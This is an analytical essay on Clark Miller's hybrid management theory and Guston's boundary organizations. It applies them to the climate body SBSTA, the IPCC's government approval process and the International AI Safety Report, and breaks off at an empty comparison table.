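# Clark Miller's hybrid management and the international science panels on AI

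## Boundary organizations, and why Miller revised the theory

Hybrid management is a theory of how international bodies handle questions that are both scientific and political. Clark Miller, then a political scientist at Iowa State University, published it in 2001 in the article "Hybrid Management". His case study is the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), a body of government delegates under the UN climate convention. Miller calls a measure, document, body or practice a hybrid if it mixes judgements of fact and value so closely that nobody can settle one without the other. The rules for counting a country's greenhouse gas emissions are an example, because someone has to decide which emissions the country should be responsible for as well as how to measure them.

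Miller wrote the article to revise David Guston's theory of "boundary organizations", which Guston had worked out on American science policy. Neither man was writing about AI, but their theories are relevant to it because governments have since backed expert panels on the subject, including the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Such panels face a difficulty familiar to students of environmental treaties. William Clark, who directed a Harvard project on environmental assessments, described it in the *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, by Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000). In UN diplomacy over the ozone layer, participants presumed that the political interests of the country producing a piece of science had tainted it. Research on advanced AI comes from a few companies in a few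 countries, so one should expect the same suspicion there.

### Boundary work and boundary objects

Philosophers spent much of the twentieth century looking for the property that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) instead asked how scientists draw the line in practice and what they gain from it. He defined boundary work as scientists' "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" to mark off other activities as non-science. Scientists gain intellectual authority, careers, and protection from political interference this way.

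Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted public money for research. His rivals were the clergy and the engineers. The clergy claimed authority over natural events, and the government would ask the Church for national prayers against cattle plague or cholera. Tyndall encouraged an experiment, never carried out, in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital and someone would compare death rates before and after. The engineers were rivals because many Britons thought that steam engines and telegraphs owed little to scientific research. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he argued against the clergy, but as a theoretical search for causes that practical engineering did not uncover when he argued against the engineers. Gieryn concluded that "science" is not a single thing with a fixed boundary.

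Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, applied the idea to government. In a 1990 study of the committees that advise US regulatory agencies, she found that policy making became harder when scientists and officials insisted on cleanly separating the science from the policy, and easier when they deliberately blurred the line. Miller (2006), in *Boundary Organizations*, pointed out that once people in Jasanoff's cases had negotiated the technical and political parts together, they often had to do a good deal of boundary work to make it look as if the two had been separate all along.

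If the line is movable, something has to keep it from moving at random. One candidate is the boundary object, a term from the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer for a thing that two communities can each use for their own purposes without giving up their identity. Guston's usual example is a patent, which scientists and politicians can both use without agreeing on what it is for. A scientist uses it to establish priority for a discovery or to make money, and a politician counts it as a sign that publicly funded research is productive.

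The terms "credibility" and "legitimacy" also recur throughout this literature. Credibility means being believed on the facts, and legitimacy means being accepted as fair and properly authorized. Other governments may consider a panel of excellent scientists credible but not legitimate if one government picked them. Participants at the 1999 workshop used both terms freely, and Clark complained in his closing remarks that the terms needed better definitions.

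### Guston's theory

Boundary objects last only as long as people on both sides go along with them. Patents, for example, may lose this role if researchers stop filing them or politicians stop caring about them. Jasanoff's finding also didn't include a measure of how much blurring helps and how much does damage. In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, his introduction to the journal issue that carried Miller's article, Guston (2001) named the dangers as the politicization of science and the "scientification" of politics. By these he meant that people in one enterprise start unthinkingly copying the norms of the other.

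His remedy was an organization that does the negotiating as its daily business. In the workshop report he gave three criteria for a boundary organization:

- It provides the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, for people to create and use boundary objects and "standardized packages". The latter are sturdier arrangements that change practice on both sides, such as a model contract for joint research between government scientists and private firms.
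- It involves people from both sides of the boundary, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
- It sits at the frontier between science and politics and has distinct lines of accountability to each.

The county agents of the US agricultural extension service, whom David Cash described at the same workshop, illustrate the last criterion. An elected county committee helps the agent set priorities and can recommend hiring or firing, but the agent's employer is the state's agricultural college. The agent therefore answers to the users of knowledge through the committee and to its producers through the college.

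Guston took the reasoning behind that criterion from principal-agent theory, which economists developed to analyse delegation. A principal delegates a task it cannot do to an agent who knows more about the work. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, uses insurance to explain the two standard problems with this arrangement. The people keenest to buy health insurance are those most likely to fall ill, so the insurer attracts the wrong customers (adverse selection), and fire insurance gives its holder a reason to commit arson (moral hazard). Politicians who fund research face both problems because they cannot easily tell which researchers share their goals or observe how hard those researchers work once funded. Scientists have sometimes presented the difficulty of controlling research as a strength. In 1884 the geologist John Wesley Powell told a congressional commission that no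 law could directly control research, because researchers had to keep changing it as they worked.

The usual remedies are incentives and monitoring by a single principal. Guston added a second principal on the other side. A boundary organization needs resources from both politicians and scientists, and each will judge it by its usefulness to them. If its staff lean towards one side, they lose the other's support, so they do best to produce things both can use and to argue out disagreements inside the organization. Guston called the arrangement almost Madisonian, after the framer of the US Constitution who wanted opposed interests to check each other. He granted that political intrusion into science is a slippery slope, as is the reverse, but thought the organization would slide down neither because it "is tethered to both". His argument assumes, though he did not dwell on it, that each principal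 has something to withhold and would notice if the organization drifted.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Guston's example is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. According to the history site Bunk, OTA had a twelve-member board, split evenly between the parties and between the chambers, and produced more than 750 studies in just over two decades. Scholars had wondered why OTA did not become politicized as other offices of policy analysis had. Guston took up the explanation that it had to satisfy Democrats and Republicans at once. Its staff negotiated the partisan differences for each study and produced a report that either party could use, and members on opposite sides of an issue sometimes cited the same report.

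In 1995 a new Republican Congress abolished OTA. Guston attributed this mainly to budget cutting. Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* lists harsher reasons from some critics at the time, who thought OTA partisan, unfocused and often too slow to help. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) presents evidence that is more awkward for the theory. A 1991 study by two Washington research institutes, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, had found OTA highly credible with members of both parties, largely because it avoided firm stands on policy. But the political scientist Bruce Bimber observed that OTA had a less formal and less institutionalized role in the policy process than Congress's other support agencies, so it was an easy choice when the cuts came.

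How much this damages Guston's theory depends on what he meant by stability. If opposed principals are supposed to keep a body neutral, OTA is decent evidence for him, since it kept a good reputation with both sides until it closed, despite its critics. If they are supposed to ensure its survival, OTA is a counterexample, and Guston invited that reading when he wrote that a successful boundary organization will "remain stable to external forces". The balancing argument explains why an organization would stay neutral, but not why anyone would take political risks to save it, and a body that is mildly useful to everybody may well have nobody who cares enough to defend it. Congress did return to the idea, creating a new office for technology assessment in 2019, according to Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023). The Ash Center (2024) describes the office as a team inside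 the Government Accountability Office, an established agency, which fits Bimber's diagnosis.

Two things complicate the OTA case. First, both of OTA's principals were politicians, so the case tests whether an organization can balance opposed principals but hardly tests the boundary between politics and science. Guston wrote only that the logic was "akin" to that of a boundary organization. Second, Charles Powers, who had helped found an institute for research on vehicle pollution that the US government and the car industry jointly funded, told the workshop that a boundary organization must rank competent truth-seeking above its own survival. Closure is not a failure by that standard, but a theory that adopted it would be hard to refute.

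### Miller's objections

Miller presented SBSTA at the same workshop as a case against the theory. He objected that Guston assumes science and politics are two fairly uniform and self-contained domains, when the institutions within each differ dramatically in how they work. The other cases at the workshop support his objection. Susanne Moser, reporting on Sea Grant, a US programme of coastal research and training, noted that the higher standing of "pure" over applied science affected whether scientists would collaborate at all. Guston's own case was an institute for seasonal climate forecasts, which was judged both by the forecasting community and by scattered farmers, fisheries and water managers in many countries. The official who funded it placed it at two boundaries, one between research and application and one between rich countries and poor ones.

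Guston can answer part of this. He never took the boundary to be natural, and in his book he argued that one can apply principal-agent analysis at any level of detail, down to a single committee chair and a single researcher. But the balancing argument becomes weaker as one describes the principals more accurately. It works when there are two opposed principals, because a tilt towards one alarms the other. When there are dozens, some will form coalitions, some will not be paying attention, and there may be no product that satisfies them all.

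Miller also held that many institutions are neither scientific nor political, and in 2006 he described the boundary as a borderland, whereas Guston's theory had implied a fine line. In the nineteenth-century asylums and prisons that Michel Foucault studied, Miller argued, knowledge and policy worked as one, and no boundary was needed or even possible. Guston would say that his theory allows for such institutions, since by his own account a boundary organization is hard to place on either side. But he still defines it by its ties to both science and politics, and the theory seems weakest when that definition is applied to SBSTA. Under the climate convention, SBSTA's members are government representatives "competent in the relevant field of expertise". They answer to their governments, and it is hard to name a scientific principal with any authority over them. Either SBSTA is not a boundary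 organization by the accountability criterion, or the criterion is too strict for international bodies. Miller kept calling it one, which amounts to loosening the criterion.

Miller's complaint about the theory's American origins is partly historical. The abstract of the 2001 article attributes the rise of boundary organizations to the long-term stability of scientific and political institutions in the United States, which allowed mediators to emerge between them. In 2006 Miller added that Americans keep science and politics unusually pure but in close contact, so that anything in the middle looks "precarious". In international politics the two are further apart, so a mediating body has more distance to cover but also more freedom to experiment, and it may have to create a boundary before it can bridge one.

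One can overdraw the contrast, given what Congress did to OTA. Guston's theory also allows for change. In his account, people continually renegotiate the boundary inside the organization, and his book describes how politicians and scientists after the Second World War took the honesty and usefulness of research for granted until that understanding began to break down in the late 1970s. But he assumes that Congress, the agencies and the research community are already in place, whereas the climate regime's institutions were still being formed. The convention dates from 1992 and SBSTA began work in 1995, and its delegates spent much of their time disputing what expert bodies the regime should have, occasionally setting up new ones. Principal-agent theory does little to explain an agent that helps decide which other bodies will take part. Clark, who was not defending Miller's model, drew a related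 conclusion from the workshop's cases. He said that every speaker had traced success and failure to how an organization did its work, and that the word "organization" made it easy to attend to structure alone.

Miller's remaining objection was about power. Guston's boundary organizations depend on approval from both sides, which Miller thought made them look weaker than they are. A body that manages hybrids can shape how scientists produce knowledge and how governments reach decisions. He reported that SBSTA's delegates behaved less like advisers than like a legislative subcommittee with authority over scientific matters. Guston's framework can explain more of this power than Miller allowed. An agent that knows more than its principal has power over it, and one school of principal-agent theory, which Guston discusses, holds that bureaucracies dominate the legislatures that fund them. Intermediaries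 can have power outside diplomacy too. *Murky Power (2012)*, a study of American think tanks, traces their effectiveness to their intermediate position. But Miller had in mind the authority to make rules, which is different from an informational advantage. It is less clear that SBSTA's authority comes from managing hybrids, because its members are governments, which can make rules in any forum for a treaty they have signed.

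Miller's accounts of how far he had departed from Guston varied. In the workshop report he called hybrid management "superior to competing models, such as that of boundary organizations", although a few pages earlier he had offered it as a way to bring that theory into line with the evidence. In the 2001 abstract he made the milder claim that he was refocusing some of the theory's central features for international use. By 2006 he was listing the construction and management of hybrids as one of five kinds of work that boundary organizations do, along with others such as building local capacity and matching research to users' needs. The later wording is easier to defend because Guston and Miller ask separate questions. Guston asks to whom a body answers, while Miller asks what work it does and which other institutions do the rest.

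## Hybrid management, function by function

Miller took the term "hybrid" from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who described modern life as a "proliferation of hybrids", meaning that people keep mixing facts with values and nature with culture in their ideas, machines and institutions. Miller used the word more narrowly, for particular things such as the rules for counting a country's emissions. Hybrid management is how people build these things, take them apart and order them in relation to one another.

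### SBSTA's mandate and what its delegates did

The countries that joined the climate convention, called its Parties, make decisions at the Conference of the Parties (COP). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which is older than the convention and separate from it, assesses published research. The Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), a committee of the Parties, receives material from the IPCC and other bodies and reports to the COP.

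Under Article 9 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, SBSTA's job is to give the COP "timely information and advice on scientific and technological matters". Its tasks include assessing the state of climate knowledge, identifying useful technologies and answering the COP's scientific questions. But Miller found that the delegates mostly asked other bodies for expert advice rather than give it themselves. They then judged together how much the advice was worth to the climate regime, and formally passed that judgement to the COP. He compared this to the behaviour of a legislative subcommittee.

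Miller perhaps made the gap between mandate and conduct look wider than it was. Article 9 describes SBSTA as "drawing upon existing competent international bodies", so its drafters expected SBSTA to rely on bodies such as the IPCC, and they allowed the COP to elaborate its functions later. However, the article does not mention certifying other people's advice, which is the source of SBSTA's influence. SBSTA still does this. According to the UNFCCC secretariat, the Parties' scientific and technical representatives decide which information goes into SBSTA's conclusions, and heads of delegation consider those conclusions when they negotiate the COP's legally binding decisions.

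### The functions

*Beyond Two Communities* (Wehrens 2013), a thesis on Dutch public health research, lists four functions from Miller's 2001 article: hybridization, deconstruction, boundary work and cross-domain orchestration. Miller used the national greenhouse gas inventory, a country's official count of its emissions, as the running example in his workshop paper, which is in the report by Guston and colleagues.

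Hybridization means combining technical and value choices into one usable standard, such as a common method for emissions inventories. For example, engineers can estimate quite well the emissions from a flight between two countries, but deciding which country should be responsible for them is a value choice. SBSTA brought experts and officials together on such questions, helped them clarify the technical requirements and the value choices, and brokered compromises. Miller reported that most of this bargaining had taken place in SBSTA since 1995.

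Deconstruction means bringing the hidden assumptions and values in a scientific claim into the open. Miller conceded that deconstruction in American courts, hearings and newspapers is often a serious obstacle to using science. He thought it useful when it made policy more transparent, and hoped it might head off later controversies. SBSTA's consensus rule made deconstruction easy. Few if any issues came to a formal vote, but everyone knew any country could halt progress, so even slight scepticism got a hearing. A government that thought the standard estimate for methane from rice paddies did not fit its own farms could hold up the method until somebody explained where the estimate came from.

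Boundary work here mainly means deciding which institution does what. Expert communities, the IPCC, SBSTA, national governments and the COP all have some claim to authority over inventories, which they divide by formal rule, informal judgement or habit. The division keeps shifting as people criticize and defend it. One formal example is a 2005 COP decision, included in a compilation by the UNFCCC (2016), in which governments recognized the IPCC's "pre-eminent and independent role" in assessing published climate science and in communicating its assessments to SBSTA.

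Miller borrowed another of Latour's terms, purification, for one way of drawing these boundaries, in which delegates declare a choice scientific or political and hand it to the matching institution. Miller insisted that the facts and values in the choice remain as mixed as before. But the label determines who decides. If delegates call a default emission factor "technical", it goes to an expert group, where a government without specialists to send will have little influence on it.

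Cross-domain orchestration coordinates formally separate bodies that depend on each other's work. COP delegates worry about the IPCC's procedures, and scientists worry about how the COP will interpret their findings. SBSTA negotiated joint programmes of work with the IPCC, wrote rules for new expert groups under its own authority, and gave the IPCC a forum where the regime could formally evaluate its advice. This coordination has continued. In 2015, according to the UNFCCC, the COP invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. The scientists' question came from a political goal, and their 2018 report became the basis for efforts to meet that goal.

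The workshop paper, written the year before the article, lists slightly different functions. Coordination is part of boundary work there, and the final function is "warranting credibility", which means getting audiences with different standards of proof to believe the same numbers. Miller described several ways SBSTA's participants tried to do this for inventories. They left some choices of method to each country, which presumably knew what its own public would believe. They set up an informal working group where delegates could bargain in private with each other and with experts. They adopted measurement rules by consensus, so that collective agreement lent weight to the value choices. They also asked IPCC working groups for default methods against which each country had to compare its own.

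Miller probably dropped warranting credibility as a function because credibility results from the others. Leaving methods to countries, for instance, is boundary work, and Wehrens gives informal working groups as an example of cross-domain orchestration. The shorter list is tidier, but warranting credibility was the only function defined by its effect on an audience. Without it, the list includes activities but no indication of whether they have succeeded.

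### Counting methane

An illustrative calculation, not Miller's own, shows how the functions connect. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane from its gas fields in a year. To add the two together, officials convert the methane to carbon dioxide equivalent using its global warming potential. This compares the heating effect of a tonne of a gas over a chosen period with that of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane has a strong heating effect but breaks down within a couple of decades, so its global warming potential is higher over a shorter period. In its latest full assessment, the IPCC put the figure for fossil methane at 29.8 over 100 years and 82.5 over 20 years.

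| Period | Methane, in million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Country's total | Methane's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 29.8 | 129.8 | 23% |
| 20 years | 82.5 | 182.5 | 45% |

The total rises by about 40% even though the country has emitted nothing more. The ranking of policies can change too. Suppose the government can either cut 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide or halve its methane. Halving the methane counts as a cut of about 15 million tonnes over 100 years, which makes it the worse option, but about 41 million over 20 years, which makes it twice as good as the carbon dioxide cut.

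Both conversion factors come from physics, but the choice between them depends on how much one cares about warming in the next two decades compared with later warming. A rule to count methane over 100 years is therefore a hybrid, and agreeing on it is hybridization. A delegate from a low-lying island might deconstruct the rule by pointing out that it makes methane look less urgent, and a delegate from a country with large cattle herds might deconstruct a 20-year rule by pointing out that it makes methane look more urgent.

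The IPCC does boundary work when it publishes values for several periods and recommends none of them, on the ground that the right choice depends on the purpose. This purification treats the values as science and leaves the choice among them to governments. It is incomplete, because the scientists' selection of periods to publish has already narrowed what governments are likely to choose. Orchestration is needed because the IPCC revises its numbers, and inventories are comparable only if everyone switches to the new ones together. SBSTA's 2009 agenda included an item on "common metrics to calculate the CO2 equivalence of greenhouse gases" (UNFCCC 2009). The Paris Agreement's reporting rules later adopted the 100-year values from the IPCC's 2013 assessment, where methane counts as 28, and governments have to agree before newer values replace them.

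### Description or explanation

The four functions provide a name for everything that happened in the methane case, but nobody could have used them to predict that governments would settle on 100 years. Worse, if nearly everything in public life is a hybrid, as Latour thought, one can probably find all four functions anywhere.

Wehrens, Bekker and Bal (2014) made the most thorough attempt to develop the framework further in *Hybrid Management Configurations in Joint Research*. They criticized Miller for hardly exploring how the functions relate to one another or who uses them for what. They studied four projects in Dutch centres where universities and public health services do research together, and conducted 52 interviews. Their main finding was that the same function can help or harm, depending on who uses it and when.

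A Rotterdam project called Healthy in the City shows the importance of timing. The university took charge of the science and the health service took charge of turning it into policy, which suited both sides. But when the researchers presented their first results, the policy staff saw no answers to their own questions, and the coordinator remembered "two hours of chaos". The team then hybridized the work by grouping possible health measures into scenarios that matched the city's policy programme, and the policy staff liked the scenarios. For the final presentation to city councillors, the team restored the boundary between science and policy. They tried to book an old-fashioned lecture theatre so that the councillors would feel they were hearing from science. The councillors did not question the quality of the results, although the one who had prompted the study said it never addressed cost-effectiveness,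 which he cared about most.

In PreCare, a trial of home visits by nurses to high-risk young mothers, who used the function mattered more. The nurses kept attacking the trial's design, because they had to offer a mother help and then perhaps tell her that she was in the control group. This was deconstruction in Miller's sense, and it exposed an ethical choice. The researchers responded with meetings, training and an expert group to rule on doubtful cases, but they kept the control group. In the Primus project, medical researchers and health promotion researchers drew a boundary against each other and eventually went separate ways. Wehrens found no hybridization or deconstruction there.

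The researchers did not conclude that boundary work fails without orchestration, and said their cases were too varied to show which strategies work best at which moments. In both projects, whom the researchers had to satisfy explains more of the outcome than which functions they performed. PreCare's American developer had insisted on a controlled trial, and the public health department behind Primus was new, insecure and under pressure from its medical centre to meet strict scientific criteria. Guston asked whom researchers have to satisfy, so Miller's framework seems to need Guston's principals before it explains much.

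John Parker and Beatrice Crona had criticized Guston's theory on different grounds in a 2012 study of university-based boundary organizations. By Wehrens's account, they objected that the groups on either side of the boundary often overlap, that an organization is not equally accountable to all of them, and that it may be unable to reconcile their demands. They described managing a boundary as continuous negotiation among inconsistent demands, with no lasting settlement. The Dutch projects support their point about unequal demands, since participants tended to treat a change made for scientific reasons as an improvement and a change made for policy reasons as possible damage, and usually accepted the latter only after a crisis.

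Parker and Crona were close to Miller in spirit, but the objection about irreconcilable demands applies to him too. Hybridization assumes that negotiators can find a standard everyone can accept. If they can't, deconstruction leaves them with a list of disagreements.

### The dispute of June 2026

Something like this happened to SBSTA in Bonn in June 2026, when delegates were negotiating what to tell the world's climate researchers about gaps in their research. This is normally one of the quieter items. The fullest account is Chatterjee's *Controversy over 'Science and Equity' at Bonn Climate Talks* (2026), which was written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, and is mostly about India's statements. But Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026) also lists the item among those on which talks were "especially fraught".

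Part of the argument was about overshoot scenarios, in which warming passes 1.5°C and then comes back down. Lowering it requires large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air, often using land. India, Kenya and the Arab Group wanted the text to mention the consequences for food security in developing countries. The small island states and the least developed countries, supported by the EU and the UK, wanted scenarios that kept the overshoot as small and short as possible, and a more general reference to the limits of carbon removal. India also wanted the text to record how little research had dealt with equity in scenarios, noting that the only work presented came from one group in a developed region. The EU preferred to highlight progress and said it could not accept a reference to equity in the passage on advances and gaps.

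This is deconstruction much as Miller described it. A scenario that cools the planet by covering farmland with trees rests on an assumption about whose farmland will be used, and India and Kenya were right to ask for that assumption to be stated. India's objection to the phrase "every increment above 1.5°C" is harder to defend. Its delegates said there was not yet evidence that every tenth of a degree would cause impacts. They may have meant only that the effect of a tenth of a degree is hard to detect. But the IPCC had already concluded in 2023, with high confidence, that every increment of warming will intensify hazards, so the delegates were reopening a finding rather than exposing a hidden value.

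At a press conference covered in Newswav's *Bonn climate talks end with mixed verdict ahead of COP31 in Turkey*, representatives of Switzerland, Sierra Leone and Pacific island states complained that delegates were increasingly challenging facts about the climate, when the talks were for finding solutions. In the negotiations, the EU proposed a reference to misinformation and disinformation. India, Kenya and the Arab Group feared that governments would use the terms against anyone who asked awkward questions. India said this had already happened to it in another negotiating room, when it brought up carbon budgets. These budgets, which are standard IPCC science, are the amounts of carbon dioxide the world can still emit within a given temperature limit.

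The two camps disagreed about the boundary between science and politics. India argued that "science is not removed from people and from society", which is close to Miller's view, while the governments at the press conference wanted to treat the state of knowledge as settled outside the negotiations. After eight rounds of consultations, the delegates adopted a text that does not mention equity, overshoot or misinformation. It notes the gaps presented in Bonn, encourages scientists to work on them, and calls for more effort to support "the integrity of information on climate change".

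Miller's hope that deconstruction might prevent later controversy got no support here. The delegates made the assumptions explicit but then could not agree on a sentence about them. One possible test for telling deconstruction from obstruction is whether the objector names the assumption at issue and says what would meet the objection. India and Kenya pass this test on land use because they asked for specific wording. But a consensus rule gives the same veto to a government that passes the test and to one that only wants delay. It also protects governments that defend the usual wording, as the EU's refusal over equity shows.

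### What would count as doing it well

Whether Bonn was a failure depends on the standard, and Miller did not supply one. In his workshop paper, he asked what normative standards people should use to judge hybrids, particularly across cultures, but said he would address only his other questions, about what hybrid activities look like and whether one can generalize about them.

Miller came closer to an answer later. *The Politics of Bridging Scales and Epistemologies*, which he wrote with Erickson, argued that global assessments too often shut people out by presenting science as a unified framework, and that better designed ones could promote inclusion, dialogue, deliberation and democracy. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) offered a more practical test, adding salience, or relevance to the decision at hand, to the familiar credibility and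 legitimacy. The Bonn talks were respectable as deliberation, since countries with very different views had their say over eight rounds. But the text has little salience, because a research funder who read it would not learn which gap to fund first.

Inclusion also takes more than letting every country attend. *Mediating science and action across multiple boundaries in the Coral Triangle* (Von Heland, Crona and Fidelman, 2014), a study of marine conservation in Southeast Asia and the Pacific, found that unequal resources limited the range of knowledge that people brought to the work. India raised a similar problem when it complained about the single group of modellers. SBSTA's consensus rule gives every government the same power to object, but not the same capacity to produce climate models, so a poorer country can take apart other countries' hybrids much more easily than it can build its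 own.

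## The IPCC and the International AI Safety Report: who writes and who approves

Much of the scientific advice that reaches SBSTA comes from the IPCC, which has its own way of combining scientists and governments. Proposals for international assessments of AI often use the IPCC as a model. When the UK government announced the guiding principles of the International AI Safety Report in 2024, it said the IPCC's practice had helped inspire them. But a scientist has final approval of the AI Safety Report, whereas governments have that role for the IPCC's best-known texts.

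### How the IPCC makes a report

The IPCC's member countries decide what it will assess. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), experts meet to draft an outline, and the member governments then decide whether they want the report and agree on its scope and budget. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors. The elected bureau of each working group chooses among the nominees, can add others, and should aim for a mix of views and regions.

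The authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research, and other experts normally have eight weeks to review it. The authors then revise the draft, and governments and experts review it together for at least another eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who are not among its authors, to help keep it balanced. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

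Governments "accept" the long chapters, which means they consider them balanced without debating the wording, and the authors stay responsible for the content. Governments "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with authors in the room. Hannah Hughes describes these sessions in *The Politics of Approval*. The chair projects the draft, about 30 pages long, on a screen, and delegates propose changes. The authors explain the findings and judge whether new wording still agrees with the chapters. Small groups leave the hall to settle the worst disagreements. Delegates have about five days but are often still on the first paragraphs at the end of the second, so most sessions end with a sleepless night. Afterwards the authors may edit the chapters to match the approved summary, so a government that changes the summary can sometimes change the chapters too.

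Every country has an equal right to object, but Hughes found that about 30 of the 100 or so governments that attend do most of the talking. The EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions when delegates approved the three main volumes of the latest assessment. At the sessions on the final synthesis reports, most of the countries that have ever attended had one delegate, who could not join two small groups at once.

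### The Berlin session of 2014

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's volume on limiting climate change, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The draft sorted countries into four income groups and showed emissions growing fastest in the two middle ones. Governments were due to adopt a new climate agreement the following year. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the volume, told the Associated Press that governments thought such figures could harm them by making them look responsible for emissions, according to Business Insider's *We're Probably Doomed On Climate*.

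Saudi Arabia wanted the income groups removed. John Broome, one of two moral philosophers among the volume's authors, wrote about the session in *A philosopher at the IPCC*. In his account, reported in Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*, other countries strongly opposed the deletion but could not prevent it, because everything in the summary needs consensus. The argument was still continuing at 4.15 in the morning. After rejecting several compromises, the delegates approved the section without the income groups. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, pointed out that the full report kept the material, but the summary is the part that most people see.

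Saudi Arabia's objection, which Third World Resurgence printed, was partly statistical. It argued that assigning countries permanently to an income group distorts the results when some of them have moved between groups. Suppose two countries were equally poor in 1970 and one of them then industrialized. If researchers sort both by their income in 2010, the industrialized country lands in a higher group, and its emissions growth since 1970 is counted there. The sorting then accounts for part of the middle groups' fast growth. Saudi Arabia also named an alternative, the five world regions that other parts of the volume used.

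This was competent deconstruction in Miller's sense. But the delegates deleted the groups when a sentence explaining the sorting problem would have met the objection as stated. As in Bonn, the consensus rule gave the objector no reason to accept a smaller change.

The same session cut most of a section on international cooperation. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins, who had co-led the underlying chapter, publicly criticized the process in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (2014). In a follow-up in Resources, *Understanding the IPCC*, he wrote that governments found the deleted passages inconsistent with their negotiating positions, though they had not questioned the science. He estimated that about 75% of the text was cut, according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, and said he gave in because refusing would have brought down the whole summary.

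### What approval gains and what it costs

Navroz Dubash and two co-authors from the same volume defended the process, arguing that government approval gives the summary more weight than other technical reports have and that insulating the scientists would make it less effective (National Geographic, 2014). *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) adds that delegates in the UN climate talks usually don't question what governments have approved at the IPCC. Approval also gives poorer countries some influence that they lack during drafting. Hughes calculated that 60% of the people who drafted the summaries for the last two assessments came from 14 countries, and about a third came from the United States, Germany and Britain alone.

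Approval binds governments less firmly than this defence suggests. India had six delegates at the 2023 session that approved the finding about increments of warming, but its delegates questioned that finding in Bonn three years later. Other governments could at least reply that India had agreed to it, which they couldn't have said about a finding that only scientists had approved.

The drawbacks are easier to document. Hughes recounts that at a 1995 session in Madrid, the Saudi delegation held up the text with repeated objections while exchanging notes with an industry lobbyist. Negotiation can also make sentences hard to read. In the Rainforest Journalism Fund article, Chris Field, who co-chaired another IPCC working group, said the approved text was entirely consistent with the science but compared some sentences to Christmas trees hung with qualifications.

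Consulting governments earlier might not help. David Victor, another of the volume's authors, told National Geographic that almost none of the 38,000 review comments contained any hint of the fight over country data. Hughes found signs of it in the governments' comments on the final draft, where one reviewer asked which countries belonged to each income group and another called broad groupings useless to policymakers. But by then the authors had about two weeks to redraft, and no redraft could have settled the governments' underlying dispute.

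Edenhofer proposed separating the roles more clearly. In PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), he described scientists as mapmakers and policymakers as navigators. Miller would call this purification, and Berlin is an awkward case for it because the governments were fighting over the map itself. Drawing the map requires choices, such as whether to group countries by income or by region. Edenhofer seems to have recognized the problem, since he also said the real challenge was the entanglement of facts and values.

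The Berlin cuts probably damaged the IPCC's usefulness more than its accuracy. The remaining sentences were still true, but negotiators preparing a new agreement lost a comparison that was removed because it was relevant to that agreement.

### How the AI Safety Report is made

No published study appears to have applied hybrid management to an AI panel, so the comparison from here on is this report's own.

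The AI Safety Report began at Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver it and agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found a permanent home (UK government 2025). An interim report followed in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Bengio's team published two shorter Key Updates between the full editions, the first in October 2025, because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report.

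Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair had the final decision on the first report's scope, writers and wording. A panel of government nominees would meet at least twice to comment on drafts. If its members disagreed, the Chair and the secretariat would look for a consensus, and the Chair would decide if they found none. Members who still objected could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. In Berlin, by contrast, the disputed material was dropped, and a reader of the summary would not know there had been a dispute.

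The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), follows the same model. Its writing team of more than 30 people had "full discretion" over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. Specialists review early drafts. Senior academics, companies, civil society organizations and the advisory panel then comment on a combined draft, and the writers use the comments where they think it appropriate. The panel had nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, and gave only technical feedback. Many nominees are closer to science than to politics. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists Brazil's nominee as a university professor and Canada's as the national chief science adviser. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Ireland's nominee said he worked as a conduit to the country's AI experts.

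The United States backed the first edition but not the second. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. Its reasons are unclear, but it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general rather than objecting to the text.

The decision changed little in the report itself, which never needed governments' approval. Researchers at American universities were still among the writers, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were still among the reviewers. But the panel's members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and nobody now has that job in the United States. This matters more than it would for most other countries because so many of the leading developers are American. A government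 that dislikes a sentence in the AI Safety Report can only send comments or take its name off, whereas at the IPCC its right of approval gives it a reason to stay and argue.

| | IPCC | AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
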